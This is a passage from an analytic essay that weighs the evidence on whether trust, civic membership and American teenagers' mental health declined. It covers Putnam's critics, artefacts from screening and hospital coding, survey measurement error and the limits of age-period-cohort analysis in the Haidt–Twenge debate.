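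Ferguson points out that suicide has risen among American adults as well. His pooled analysis of experiments found no clear benefit from cutting down on social media, though Haidt and Rausch dispute how he combined the studies. In *Panic First, Evidence Later*, Grimes and Ohakpougwu (2026) group all three critics with others who object, among other things, that the effects are negligible and that they vary from person to person. Both can be true, but a tiny average effect can hide serious harm to a few people, and Ford suspects that a small group of very vulnerable teenagers is being hurt.

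In October 2026, newly released court documents indicated that Meta had tried to turn academics against Haidt. Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, denied that Meta funds her research or had ever approached her to influence what she says. boyd wrote that many of Haidt's critics had known nothing about Meta's effort.

### What they conceded in Virginia

Haidt and Odgers publicly discussed their differences at the University of Virginia on 8 October 2024. Carr and Somers report in the university's account that both accepted that young Americans' mental health had worsened. Odgers cited emergency visits and suicides among girls. She thought that more screening, new diagnostic definitions and greater openness explained part of the recorded rise. Haidt replied that American health policy could not explain increases abroad. Odgers was sceptical of his comparisons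 between countries. Techdirt's *Jonathan Haidt’s Claims On Kids & Tech Crumble Under Scrutiny*, an article hostile to Haidt, quotes her as saying that symptoms and suicide had generally been declining in Europe, Canada and Australia.

Haidt and Odgers agreed that the companies should protect young users better and that schools should be phone-free, although Odgers had expressed doubts about bans on mobile devices in her Nature review. Haidt presented his age limits as "norms" rather than bans, but he had already written that his minimum age of 16 for social media would work much better if backed by law.

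Haidt and Odgers both admitted that the existing research was inadequate. Odgers said that 90 per cent of the studies could not separate cause from effect. Haidt complained of "blender studies", which mix social media with television and web browsing, or girls with boys, and so dilute any harm. He expected studies of social media alone, with separate results for girls, to support his view, according to the Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *Understanding the Data*. Odgers answered that some studies already looked at social media specifically, and she did not share his confidence about what new ones would find.

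## Whether trust, social life and teenage mental health really declined

At the Virginia event, Odgers attributed part of the recorded rise in teenage mental illness to more screening, new definitions and greater openness. Putnam's critics had similarly suspected in the 1990s that his figures reflected what he had chosen to count, and that people's lives had changed less than the figures suggested. Both objections turned out to be partly right.

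### Old clubs and new ones

In *The Data Just Don't Show Erosion of America's "Social Capital"* (1996), Everett Ladd, a political scientist who directed the Roper Center, an archive of opinion polls, argued that Putnam had counted the organisations that were declining and missed the ones replacing them. One of Putnam's examples was the national Parent-Teacher Association, whose membership fell from more than 12 million in 1964 to about 7 million in the mid-1990s. Ladd answered that many parents had moved to local school groups that paid no dues to the national body, so they could attend the same meetings as before without being counted. In his 2000 book Putnam accepted that this explained part of the fall, but not all of it.

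Any count based only on an old list of organisations misses those founded later, so it can show a decline even when total membership is steady. Suppose every club lasts forty years, and a new one of the same size opens whenever one closes. Total membership never changes, but by 2000 the clubs on a list drawn up in 1960 will have no members.

Surveys avoid some of the problem because they question people instead of organisations. But the General Social Survey counted how many of sixteen types of group each person belonged to, so joining a second sports club did not raise the count. Frank Baumgartner and Jack Walker warned in *Survey Research and Membership in Voluntary Associations* (1988) that the question missed much of the growth in membership.

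In *Is Social Capital Declining in the United States?* (1999), the sociologist Pamela Paxton separately measured the components that Putnam had grouped together as social capital. For each one she used several questions from the same survey, covering about twenty years to 1994, so that no trend depended on the wording of a single question. Trust in other people fell, but she found no general decline in trust in institutions and no decline in association, which she measured by group memberships and evenings spent with neighbours and friends. Americans were seeing less of their neighbours but more of friends who lived elsewhere.

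Putnam's largest figure for the fall in membership was adjusted for rising education, which makes sense when looking for causes. The smaller, unadjusted figure is the right one for judging whether Americans simply had fewer ties in 1994 than in 1974, and on Paxton's broader measure there is no decline.

### The missing confidants

In 2006 close friendship seemed to be declining too. Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and Matthew Brashears reported in *Social Isolation in America* that Americans had lost about a third of their confidants in two decades. The General Social Survey asked people in 1985 and 2004 to name those with whom they had discussed important matters in the past six months. The average number of names fell from 2.9 to 2.1, and the share of people who named nobody rose from 10 per cent to almost 25 per cent.

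Claude Fischer, a sociologist at Berkeley, did not believe the 2004 General Social Survey's finding that Americans' social networks had shrunk. In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks: An Artifact?* (2009), he pointed out that many of the people who named no confidants were married, belonged to several groups, or seemed well connected in their other answers. There was no comparable drop in how often people said they saw friends and relatives. He suspected that the interview itself had produced the result. In 2004 the question about confidants came after a long series about group memberships, when people were tired, and each name they gave brought more questions about that person, so naming nobody was the quickest answer.

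In *Social Isolation in America: An Artifact* (2013), Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin found that some interviewers on the 2004 survey had recorded implausibly high numbers of people with no confidants, while others had not. The number of confidants people report should not depend on who interviews them, so the survey is poor evidence that Americans had lost their confidants, though this doesn't prove that they hadn't. The mistake was hard to spot because the result agreed with what readers of *Bowling Alone* already expected.

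### Trust, membership and time together since then

The decline in trust is the part of Putnam's claim that has held up best. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who thought most people could be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in One Another* (2025) also reported 34 per cent, based on Pew's own survey from 2023 and 2024. The two surveys use different methods, so their results may match partly by chance, but nothing suggests that trust has since recovered or fallen steeply again.

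How far American civic life has declined depends on how it is measured. Religious and union membership has kept falling. Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque in 1999 and 47 per cent in 2020. The share of employees in trade unions fell from 20 per cent in 1983 to just under 10 per cent in 2024. Volunteering has been steadier. According to the Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering, 30 per cent of Americans volunteered through an organisation in 2019, 23 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic, and 28 per cent in 2023.

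Time diaries give the clearest recent evidence that Americans spend less time together. *The Anti-Social Century* (2025), an article in The Atlantic, used the government's American Time Use Survey to show that face-to-face socialising fell by more than 20 per cent between 2003 and 2023, and by more than 35 per cent among people under 25. The diaries are harder to dismiss than the confidants survey because they cover every year and people report only on the day before. Ladd's objection still applies in a new form. An evening spent talking to friends over a headset does not count as face-to-face socialising, and the two sides disagree partly about whether it should.

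In the *World Happiness Report 2026* by Helliwell and colleagues, a chapter by Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy uses four rounds of the European Social Survey, covering 30 countries between 2016 and 2024. Reported trust in other people, trust in institutions and frequency of social meetings fell most among Generation Z, born from 1997 on, and among women of the generation before. People everywhere also became more likely to think that they took part in fewer social activities than others of their age. That last result probably shows a change in how people imagine other people's social lives. It can't simply reflect a drop in activity, because if everyone had cut back equally, the average answer should have stayed the same.

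### Asking teenagers, and counting their diagnoses

The four main kinds of record on teenage mental health are survey answers, diagnoses, hospital visits and deaths. The figures from each can rise for reasons unrelated to how teenagers feel.

One widely quoted American source is the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs in schools every two years. It asks high school students whether, in the past year, they felt so sad or hopeless for at least two weeks that they stopped some of their usual activities. *Teen Mental Health Showing Signs of Improvement* (Langreo, 2024) reports that 42 per cent answered yes in 2021 and 40 per cent in 2023, compared with 30 per cent a decade earlier.

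Such answers don't depend on doctors or hospitals, but they do depend on the setting. In the 2023 school survey, 9 per cent of students said they had attempted suicide in the past year. In the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which people answer in their homes or online, 2.9 per cent of those aged 12 to 17 said so, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal mental health agency that runs it. The slight differences in dates and age groups are unlikely to explain a threefold gap. Teenagers may admit more in a classroom than at home with a parent nearby, or may understand "attempt" differently depending on the surrounding questions. A trend within either survey can still be accurate if the bias stays the same from year to year.

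In 2023, Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis, which holds that campaigns to raise awareness of mental illness may have contributed to the rise in reported symptoms. The campaigns encourage people to report symptoms they would once have kept quiet about, which makes the records more accurate. But they may also teach some people to see ordinary unhappiness as a disorder, and a teenager who thinks of herself as anxious may then avoid situations that worry her and become more anxious. If so, part of the rise would be better reporting, part would be relabelling, and part would be real illness that the campaigns helped cause. Researchers can't tell these apart using a survey that asks only about symptoms.

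Diagnoses depend even more on how readily people seek and provide help. In the National Survey of Children's Health, the share of American teenagers reported by their parents to have diagnosed anxiety rose from 10 per cent in 2016 to 16 per cent in 2023. Either more illness or more visits to the doctor could produce that rise. Treatment and illness also overlap only partly. According to SAMHSA, about 7.0 million teenagers received mental health treatment in 2025, while 3.7 million had a major depressive episode, meaning at least two weeks of depression with other symptoms that interfere with daily life. Only 2.1 million were in both groups, so about seven in ten of those treated had not had a major depressive episode that year, and more than four in ten of those who had one went untreated.

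### How a new code can look like an epidemic

Hospital figures on self-harm depend on how staff record the reason for each visit, though they seem more objective than questionnaires. Until October 2015, American hospitals recorded an overdose with a code for poisoning and were supposed to add a separate code if it was deliberate. Staff often left out the second code. ICD-10, the classification that replaced this system, includes the intent in the poisoning code.

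Suppose a hospital treats 60 teenagers a year for deliberate overdoses but used to record only 30 of them as deliberate. Under the new system it records all 60 that way. Its figures for self-harm double, although the number of overdoses has not changed.

Advice on screening can have a similar effect. In 2011 the federal health department recommended that doctors screen adolescent girls for depression every year, and insurers had to cover the cost. A doctor who asks every girl about suicidal thoughts will find some who would never have raised the subject and will send a few of them to hospital. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie used New Jersey hospital records in *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?* (2023) and found that suicide-related visits jumped after the screening advice and again after the coding change. They found that these jumps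 accounted for nearly all of the apparent rise in the state.

Other evidence suggests that changes in recording don't explain all of the national rise. Felton cites Choi and colleagues (2025), who found that emergency visits for self-harm still rose substantially after they allowed for coding changes. Both this and the New Jersey result can be correct, because New Jersey is only one state and its suicide-related visits include patients who had suicidal thoughts but had not hurt themselves, a group that more screening would enlarge. *Suicide-Related ER Visits In Children Rise* (Thompson, 2026) reports a 74 per cent increase in children's emergency visits for self-harm or suicide between 2016 and 2022. The switch to ICD-10 can't explain that increase, because it was complete before the period began, but later guidance on recording suicidal thoughts may explain some of it.

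The shape of a rise helps to identify its source. A change in coding should produce a sudden step on the same date for boys, girls and adults, so it is a less likely explanation for a slow climb confined to teenage girls. Screening could still explain such a climb, because the 2011 screening advice was specifically about girls. The fact that girls' figures rose most therefore doesn't rule out an artefact.

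The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021, according to the CDC, and changes in screening and hospital coding don't cause deaths. Williams (2026), in *Girls’ suicide rate among ages 10 to 14 soars, study finds*, reports that the rate for girls of that age more than quadrupled between 2007 and 2024. It started at around 0.5 per 100,000, so the increase was between one and two extra deaths a year for every 100,000 girls. That is a terrible change, but it involves too few girls to show how the rest were feeling.

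Suicide trends also depend on the starting year and on which methods people have access to. Among those aged 15 to 19, the rate was about 11 per 100,000 in 1990, under 7 in 2007 and nearly 12 in 2017. A graph that begins in 2007 makes the rise look unprecedented, although it returned the rate to roughly its 1990 level. According to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), 57 per cent of American suicides involved a firearm in 2025, up from 50 per cent in 2015. Attempts with a gun are usually fatal, so deaths can rise without any increase in despair if more people at risk have access to one.

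Taken together, the records support a real worsening in American teenagers' mental health in the 2010s, especially among girls, but they don't establish its size. Suicides and distress reported in anonymous surveys both rose, and neither measure depends much on how hospitals record cases. The steepest increases, however, tend to appear in hospital records, where reporting changed most.

### American teenagers since 2021

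Most of the figures have improved since 2021. The table combines data from the household survey, the school survey and hospitals. The household survey figures come from the American Hospital Association for 2021 and 2024 and from a CBS News report for 2023. The hospital data come from *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues. CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) reports a statistically significant fall in the 2025 school survey.

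| Measure | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive episode in past year, ages 12–17 | 20.8% | 18.1% | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| Serious thoughts of suicide in past year, ages 12–17 | 12.9% | – | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Persistent sadness or hopelessness, high school students | 42% | 40% | no survey | lower than 2023 |
| Visits for suspected suicide attempts per 10,000 emergency visits, ages 12–17 | 99.6 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 78.9 |

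The improvement took several years to become clear. When the 2023 household survey came out, CBS News described the rate of major depressive episodes as roughly flat since 2021, which was a fair reading at the time.

How far the rate has fallen back towards its pre-pandemic level is less certain. The household survey showed major depressive episodes nearly doubling, from 8 per cent of teenagers in 2010 to 15.7 per cent in 2019, and it put the rate at 15.1 per cent in 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, however, the survey changed its questions and began interviewing many people online. SAMHSA (2025) treats only the results from 2021 onwards as comparable, so the 2025 figure cannot be reliably compared with those from before the pandemic.

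The size of the decline in the hospital figures also depends on how it is measured. Suspected suicide attempts fell by 20.8 per cent between 2021 and 2025 as a share of all emergency visits by teenagers. In the same hospitals, the average number of such visits fell from 3,800 a month to 3,295, or 13 per cent. The share fell further than the number because teenagers' emergency visits for all reasons rose by 9 per cent. Singichetti and colleagues also note that 2021 was an unusually bad year to start from, and that the rate rose a little between 2024 and 2025. Over the whole period, the share fell by 22 per cent for girls and 9 per cent for boys.

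According to the CDC, more students in the school survey reported persistent sadness in 2025 than in 2015, but fewer said they had been injured in a suicide attempt. Sadness may have spread while its most dangerous results became rarer, or students in 2025 may have described the same feelings in stronger words. Whether teenagers are worse off overall than in 2015 depends on which of the two measures matters more.

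### Where else young people became unhappier

Haidt and Odgers disagreed in Virginia about whether the decline was international. Two large surveys now seem to support opposite answers.

The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) compares the ratings of people under 25 in 2006–2010 with those in 2023–2025. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the average fell by 0.86 points, while older people's ratings hardly changed. All four countries ranked between 122nd and 133rd of 136 for the change in young people's ratings. But young people's ratings rose in 85 of the 136 countries.

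Haidt and Rausch describe the declines in teenage wellbeing as nearly universal, citing PISA, the international study of 15-year-olds at school. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction fell by a statistically significant amount in 40 of 47 countries and territories, and rose significantly only in South Korea. Between 2012 and 2018, loneliness at school increased in 34 of 35.

The two surveys contradict each other less than they appear to. PISA covers 15-year-olds over three years, while the Gallup comparison covers people aged 15 to 24 over more than fifteen, so satisfaction could have fallen between 2015 and 2018 in a country where young people were still happier in 2025 than in 2006. PISA also leaves out most of the poorer countries in the Gallup list, where many of the gains occurred. Its samples include thousands of pupils in each country, so a small drop can be statistically significant,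 and the count of 40 countries shows how widespread the drops were, not how large. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people of all ages in a country each year, so its figures for the young in any single country are rough. The 2022 round of PISA has no data on life satisfaction for the four countries where Gallup found the largest falls, so the two surveys can't be checked against each other there.

The Gallup decline was also a fall from a great height. A second comparison by Helliwell and colleagues, using slightly different years, allows the levels to be worked out:

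| Under-25s' position on the ladder | 2006–2011 | Change | 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 7.54 | −0.81 | 6.73 |
| Western Europe | 7.31 | −0.31 | 7.00 |
| UK and Ireland | 7.33 | −0.42 | 6.91 |
| Latin America | 6.40 | +0.26 | 6.67 |

Young people in the English-speaking countries are now about as satisfied as young Latin Americans, who started more than a point lower. The English-speaking countries therefore stand out much more for how far young people's satisfaction has fallen than for how low it is now.

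The order of the countries is different on another question in the same surveys, about whether people felt worry, sadness or anger during much of the previous day. Among the young, such feelings became more common by 6.4 percentage points in the UK and Ireland and by 5.1 points in the four countries with the largest fall on the ladder, though the gap is too small to be sure of. In Latin America they hardly changed.

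National surveys can also differ from Gallup's. Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, points out that self-reported distress among young Australians has dropped sharply since 2022 and is approaching its 2012 level. He says that hospital admissions for self-injury are almost back to their 2008–09 level. His article argues against Australia's social media ban, and he takes the figures as a sign that the crisis passed by itself. Yet Australia is one of the four countries where Gallup found steep declines. Gallup compares a three-year average with a much earlier period, so its figures would be slow to show a recent recovery. Young Australians may also feel less distressed than in 2022 but still rate their lives lower than young people did in 2008.

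The share of young people using social media varied little across these regions. In 2022, about 96 per cent in both the English-speaking countries and Western Europe had used it in the past month, compared with 90 per cent in Latin America. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that differences in use don't account for the large drops in the English-speaking countries. But these figures count any use in the past month, so they don't distinguish a girl who sends one photograph from a girl who scrolls for six hours a night.

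### How many hours teenagers really spend

Estimates of how long teenagers spend on social media differ widely too. Haidt and Rausch give nearly five hours a day for the average American teenager, but that includes about two hours of YouTube, which many people would call television. Helliwell and colleagues, in the official summary, quote an international average of two and a half hours, based on PISA. Part of the gap may be a real difference between countries, and part is a disagreement about what counts as social media.

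Nearly all such figures rely on people's own estimates, which are often inaccurate. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (2021), Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled studies that had both self-reports and device logs, and found a correlation of only 0.38 between the two. Questionnaires about problematic or addictive use matched the logs even less well.

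If the errors are random, they hide harm. Heavy users who guess low end up among the light users, and light users who guess high end up among the heavy ones, so the two groups look more alike than they are. When the errors have nothing to do with mood, the correlation that a researcher observes is roughly the true one multiplied by the correlation between reports and logs:

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × 0.38

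An observed correlation of 0.13 between use and depression would then imply a true correlation of about 0.34. Defenders of the social media hypothesis can reasonably say that such poor measurement would produce small correlations even if the harm were considerable.

Errors in self-reported phone use may well depend on mood. Suppose two girls each spend three hours a day on Instagram. One is cheerful and guesses two hours. The other is depressed, feels she wastes her life on her phone, and guesses five. With enough girls like them, a survey will find that heavier users are more depressed, even though everyone's use is the same. Heather Shaw, David Ellis and colleagues compared several ways of measuring phone use in *Quantifying Smartphone "Use"* (2020). In their main sample, the link with poor mental health was about four times as strong for a questionnaire on smartphone addiction as for logged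 use. This fits Ellis's doubts about such questionnaires, many of which ask about guilt and loss of control, which depressed people feel about many things.

The way pupils answer surveys can also distort the results. In PISA, the heaviest users were more likely than light users to report very low life satisfaction, but also more likely to give it a perfect 10, especially among boys. Some of the pupils who chose 10 may really be thriving, but others may have ticked the last box on every question, which would record them as both the heaviest users and the most satisfied.

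Phone logs remove the guesswork from measuring screen time, but they miss the hours a teenager spends on a laptop or a friend's phone, and they may count time when an app is open but unused. They also can't show what she was doing in the app.

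## Inferring causes from timing and birth cohorts

Putnam and Haidt both rely on timing to identify a cause. Americans who grew up before television were more engaged in civic life than those who grew up with it, and teenagers' mental health worsened at about the time they got smartphones. To infer a cause from this timing, a researcher has to know which people changed and when, and a national average doesn't show that.

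Researchers split a national trend into age, period and cohort effects. Age effects are differences due to age. In Putnam's example, everyone's close-up eyesight gets worse as they get older, but the demand for reading glasses hardly changes, because young people keep replacing the old. Period effects change everyone who lives through certain years, as when Americans of all ages lost trust in their government between 1965 and 1975. Cohort effects, which Putnam calls generational, are lasting differences between people born at different times. They can change a country without any individual changing, as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood.

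### Three explanations for the same nine numbers

The difficulty is that a person's age and birth year add up to the current year. This table gives invented percentages of people who say most others can be trusted.

| Age | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Trust is falling at every age, and older people always trust more than younger ones. Perhaps each later year of birth lowers trust by half a point, and each person's trust stays the same for life. People born in 1960 would then score 40 at ages 20, 40 and 60, as they do in the table.

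But perhaps birth year makes no difference. People might gain half a point with each year of age, while changing conditions lower everyone's trust by half a point each calendar year. That would also produce all nine numbers. A stranger explanation fits too: ageing adds a whole point a year, changing conditions subtract a whole point a year, and each later year of birth adds half a point. In that case, the young are the most trusting generation yet, but their trust is low because of their age and the period they live in.

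The algebra shows that there is no end to such explanations. Write the trend as

trust = *m* + *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year

where *m* is a constant and *a*, *p* and *c* are the age, period and cohort slopes. Now add any number *d* to *a* and to *c*, and subtract it from *p*. The prediction changes by

*d* × (age + birth year − year)

which is always zero, because the part in brackets is zero for everyone. In the table, *d* = 0.5 turns the first explanation into the second, and *d* = 1 turns it into the third.

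Even a complete record of everyone's life would leave the same choice between explanations based on age, birth year and historical period. In the newsletter LIFE (2025), the psychologist Julia Rohrer points out that following the same people for decades keeps birth year fixed, but those people still get older as historical conditions change.

The data do determine some sums of the slopes. In the table, *a* + *p* must be zero, because trust doesn't change among people born in the same year, and *c* + *p* must be −0.5, because trust at each age falls every year. The data can also locate departures from a straight line. If trust dipped in 2001 at every age, the dip must be a period effect, since an age effect would reach different cohorts in different years.

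This works only if the effects of age, period and cohort are additive. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that they usually aren't, and that a cohort effect is better understood as an event that affects people differently depending on their age at the time. Haidt's claim has that form, because he thinks smartphones did the most damage to people who were going through puberty when the phones arrived.

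Some statistical methods for separating age, period and cohort effects produce a unique answer only by adding an assumption. In *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, Matsumoto (2023) tested three such methods on 13 patterns of artificial data with known effects. Two of the methods recovered the true effects in only 4 of the 13 cases, and the third did so in 10. When they failed, they estimated a cohort slope close to zero. All three methods favour small effects, and they penalise a steep cohort slope most heavily because a survey covers more birth cohorts than ages or years. A researcher who uses them may therefore find little difference between generations because of the method itself.

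### How Putnam dated the cause to the 1940s and 1950s

Older Americans belonged to more groups than younger ones and trusted people more. Putnam first took this to mean that people settle into community life as they age. He then tracked birth cohorts across surveys. The first baby boomers, born in 1947, were 25 in 1972 and 47 in 1994, so if ageing explained the difference, their engagement should have risen. But the engagement of successive cohorts fell more often than it rose. Putnam concluded that older people were more engaged because of when they had been young.

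With education held constant, Americans born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 groups each, and those born in the late 1960s to about 1.1. Between 50 and 60 per cent of the older group trusted other people, compared with 25 per cent of the younger. Engagement was high among people born in the first third of the twentieth century, then fell almost continuously from those born in the early 1930s to those born in the 1960s.

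If people form civic habits in youth and keep them, the cause of civic decline must have acted in the 1940s and 1950s, even though club membership fell later. Putnam explained the delay partly by the boom in college education, which had kept engagement up for a while. It also takes decades for a new generation to outnumber the old one. The "long civic generation" made up 62 per cent of voters in 1960 and still 31 per cent in 1992. The upheavals of the 1960s came too late to have shaped the first of the less civic cohorts, but the spread of television through American homes in the 1950s seemed to fit the timing.

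To choose between explanations, Putnam assumed that ageing by itself has little effect on engagement until very late in life. His comparison of people with their younger selves shows only that ageing and changing social conditions together did not raise engagement. The surveys would have shown the same results if people became more engaged as they aged, but social conditions reduced everyone's engagement by slightly more. In that case, the cause affected adults of all ages in the 1970s and 1980s, and political disillusion or rising inequality would be better candidates than childhood television viewing.

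Putnam allowed for some period effect. Two surveys had asked the same question about trust roughly ten years apart, and people born in the same years were 5 to 10 points less trusting in the later one. He attributed this to a general decline in the 1980s, which he judged much smaller than the differences between generations. But if ageing makes people more trusting, the period effect must have been larger than the measured drop, because ageing would have offset part of it.

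Later data show the same pattern over a much longer period. In *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, Fosse (2023) analysed the answers that 41,126 Americans gave to the trust question between 1972 and 2018. Using a model, he estimated that 38 per cent of people born around 1952 trusted others when they were about 20, and 40 per cent did when they were about 65. Among people aged 18 to 22, trust fell from 38 per cent in the early 1970s to 20 per cent in the late 2010s. As with the invented table, a generational explanation seems obvious from these figures but may be wrong.

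Fosse reports the sums that the data fix. On the scale of his model, where negative numbers mean falling trust, the age and period slopes add up to −0.192 and the cohort and period slopes to −0.677. Setting one slope to zero is then enough to work out the other two:

| Assumption | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing has no effect | 0 | −0.192 | −0.485 |
| Birth year has no effect | +0.485 | −0.677 | 0 |
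| The times have no effect | −0.192 | 0 | −0.677 |

Generational differences account for 72 per cent of the fall in trust among people of a given age under Putnam's assumption (first row), but for none of it in the second row.

A researcher who doesn't want to set any slope to exactly zero can narrow the range with weaker assumptions, a method that Fosse developed with the sociologist Christopher Winship. Many readers would accept that ageing doesn't make people less trusting and that people born later are not naturally more trusting. Under these two assumptions, Fosse's figures show that generational differences could account for anything from none to 72 per cent of the fall. The assumptions therefore exclude some odd explanations but do little to settle the dispute.

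Other analysts of the same survey have disagreed. In *Age, Period, and Cohort Effects on Social Capital* (2012), Schwadel and Stout found that trust had fallen across both periods and cohorts, but that membership of formal groups was fairly stable apart from high levels among people born in the early 1920s and early 1930s. Their method tends to flatten cohort slopes, which makes their finding of a generational fall in trust more convincing. An analysis published by the London School of Economics (2015) found little sign of such a fall after adjusting for education, race, religion and other traits. But if later generations trust less partly because they are less religious, adjusting for religion hides a real difference between generations.

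The bend in Putnam's cohort pattern is better evidence than its slope, because a steady effect of age or period can't produce a bend. But the bend comes slightly too early for his argument about television. Engagement began to fall with people born in the early 1930s, and someone born in 1932 turned 18 in 1950, when only about a tenth of homes had a television. Downey, in *Who Is More Trusting*, finds that trust rose among cohorts born from the 1900s to the 1940s and then fell by more than 30 percentage points over 60 years. This later turning point better fits the spread of television during childhood. Even so, a bend shows only that the trend got worse. If the change were divided differently between age, period and cohort effects, trust might have been rising from one generation to the next and then levelled off.

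### Finding the break around 2012

The case against smartphones depends on a much more precise date. In *Here are 13 Other Explanations For The Adolescent Mental Health Crisis*, Twenge (2023) recalls that she noticed a change around 2012 or 2013, when more teenagers in large surveys said they were lonely and didn't enjoy life, and that she looked for a cause afterwards. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, Haidt calls 2012 an "elbow" in the American data, the point where a fairly level line turns upwards.

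Finding an elbow by eye is risky, and a formal method can mislead too. Suppose a rate rises by 0.1 points in the first year, 0.2 in the second, 0.3 in the third and so on. The curve is smooth, with no sudden change in any year. If a researcher fits two straight lines that meet at an elbow, the best fit will put the elbow in the middle of the years she has plotted. With data from 2004 to 2020 it will be in 2012, and with data from 2008 to 2020 it will be in 2014.

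Twenge's figures show a sharper change. Depressive symptoms among American 17- and 18-year-olds changed little between 1989 and 2011, so the rise that followed was not just a long-running increase speeding up. But the surveys can't date the start of the rise very precisely. The CDC's school survey takes place every two years. PISA asked pupils about loneliness in 2003 but not again until 2012, so it can't show whether loneliness had begun to rise by 2010.

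The date when the rise began also depends on which outcome is measured. Felton notes that teenage suicide began to rise around 2008, not 2012. The first iPhone had gone on sale only the year before, and few teenagers had one. Something else may have started the rise and phones may have added to it later, or suicide and depression may have had different causes.

Twenge cites suicide and self-harm as evidence that teenagers really became more depressed, not just more willing to say so. If suicide and depression rose for the same reason, that reason was probably at work before most teenagers had smartphones, which is awkward for her argument. If they rose for different reasons, the suicide figures are weaker evidence that depression rose.

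The start year matters too, because suicide among older teenagers was also high around 1990. Ferguson complains that graphs of teenage distress often leave out such earlier peaks. Twenge answers that suicide rates for ages 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 were considerably higher in 2016–2021 than in 1988–1994, though rates for ages 15 to 19 were almost the same. She attributes the earlier peak to cheap guns and a wave of violence that also raised the homicide rate, and finds it striking that suicide returned to that level in a much safer decade. This is a fair reply to the idea that suicide just moves in cycles. But her explanation also means that teenage suicide can reach today's level without social media, so the level alone is weak evidence about the cause.

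### Was it only the young?

A shock that affected everyone should have raised depression among middle-aged adults too. According to Twenge, the share of Americans aged 35 to 64 with major depression stayed about the same between 2005 and 2021, while it rose steeply among teenagers and young adults. This counts against explanations in which life got worse for everybody, and against the theory that parents' depression caused their children's.

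*Changes in Parents' Mental Health*, published on Haidt's site, accepts the critics' premise that adults of parental age have higher suicide rates than teenagers and that those rates have been rising. Odgers similarly wrote in her review that suicide had been increasing in most age groups for twenty years. A cause specific to teenagers is a reasonable explanation for the depression figures, but for suicide it has to explain why rates rose more among teenagers than among adults.

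Adults bought smartphones in the same years, but their rate of depression stayed steady, which also needs explaining. Haidt argues that puberty makes people more sensitive to the effects of phones. That is plausible, but it allows his theory to fit either result, because he could also have blamed phones if depression had risen among the middle-aged.

His answer leads to a test. If using a phone through puberty does lasting damage, people born around 2000 should still be more depressed in their thirties than earlier cohorts were at that age. If the harm comes only from current use, they should improve when they use their phones less or when the products get better. A survey of teenagers can't distinguish between these possibilities, because their predictions differ only as the teenagers grow up.

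Fewer Americans aged 12 to 17 were depressed in 2025 than in 2021, even though the 2025 group, born between about 2007 and 2013, had smartphones around them throughout puberty. The end of the pandemic is an obvious reason, but anyone who thinks going through puberty with smartphones harms each new cohort still has to explain why the later-born teenagers are doing better.

### The rivals on the same dates

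Twenge lists every other explanation she has come across and checks each against the timing, the groups affected and the other countries involved. Some of the 13 are not causes, such as the claim that teenagers have become more willing to report symptoms. The possible causes include the financial crisis, pressure at school, opioids and the loss of independence in childhood.

Twenge rejects the financial crisis as a cause because American unemployment was falling between 2012 and 2019, while teenage depression rose. This is convincing if a recession makes teenagers depressed only while it lasts. But an early shock could show up years after the economy had recovered. A child who was eight when her father lost his job in 2009, for example, turned 13 in 2014. The crisis also fits the start of the rise in suicide better than smartphones do. The best evidence against the crisis as a cause is that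 depression rose faster among better-off teenagers, which is hard to explain by hardship, however delayed its effects.

The American data count more clearly against school pressure as an explanation. Teenagers there reported spending less time on homework than in the 1990s and were less likely to say that pupils competed hard for grades. However, Twenge and her colleagues found that, mostly in Europe, reported school pressure rose at the same time as anxiety. Twenge gives two reasons to discount this. Internet use tracked the rise in anxiety more closely, and anxious teenagers may feel more pressure whatever their schools do. The second reason applies equally to phones, since anxious teenagers may also spend more time online.

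Twenge argues against opioids as a cause of the rise in teenage depression because overdose deaths were concentrated among the middle-aged, whereas depression rose most among the young. This would be a good objection to a theory that teenagers were taking the drugs, but Odgers is concerned with children whose parents were addicted or died, and those parents would be middle-aged. Twenge's stronger argument is that opioid deaths rose sharply in some parts of the country and little in others, while teenage depression rose nationwide.

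Twenge takes declining independence more seriously than any other rival explanation. From the 1990s on, fewer American teenagers learned to drive, dated or went out with friends, but teenagers' depressive symptoms changed little before 2011. She concludes that lost independence can't by itself explain the timing of the rise in symptoms. In his introduction to her article, Haidt agrees but adds that lost independence weakened children over several decades until phones pushed them "over the edge".

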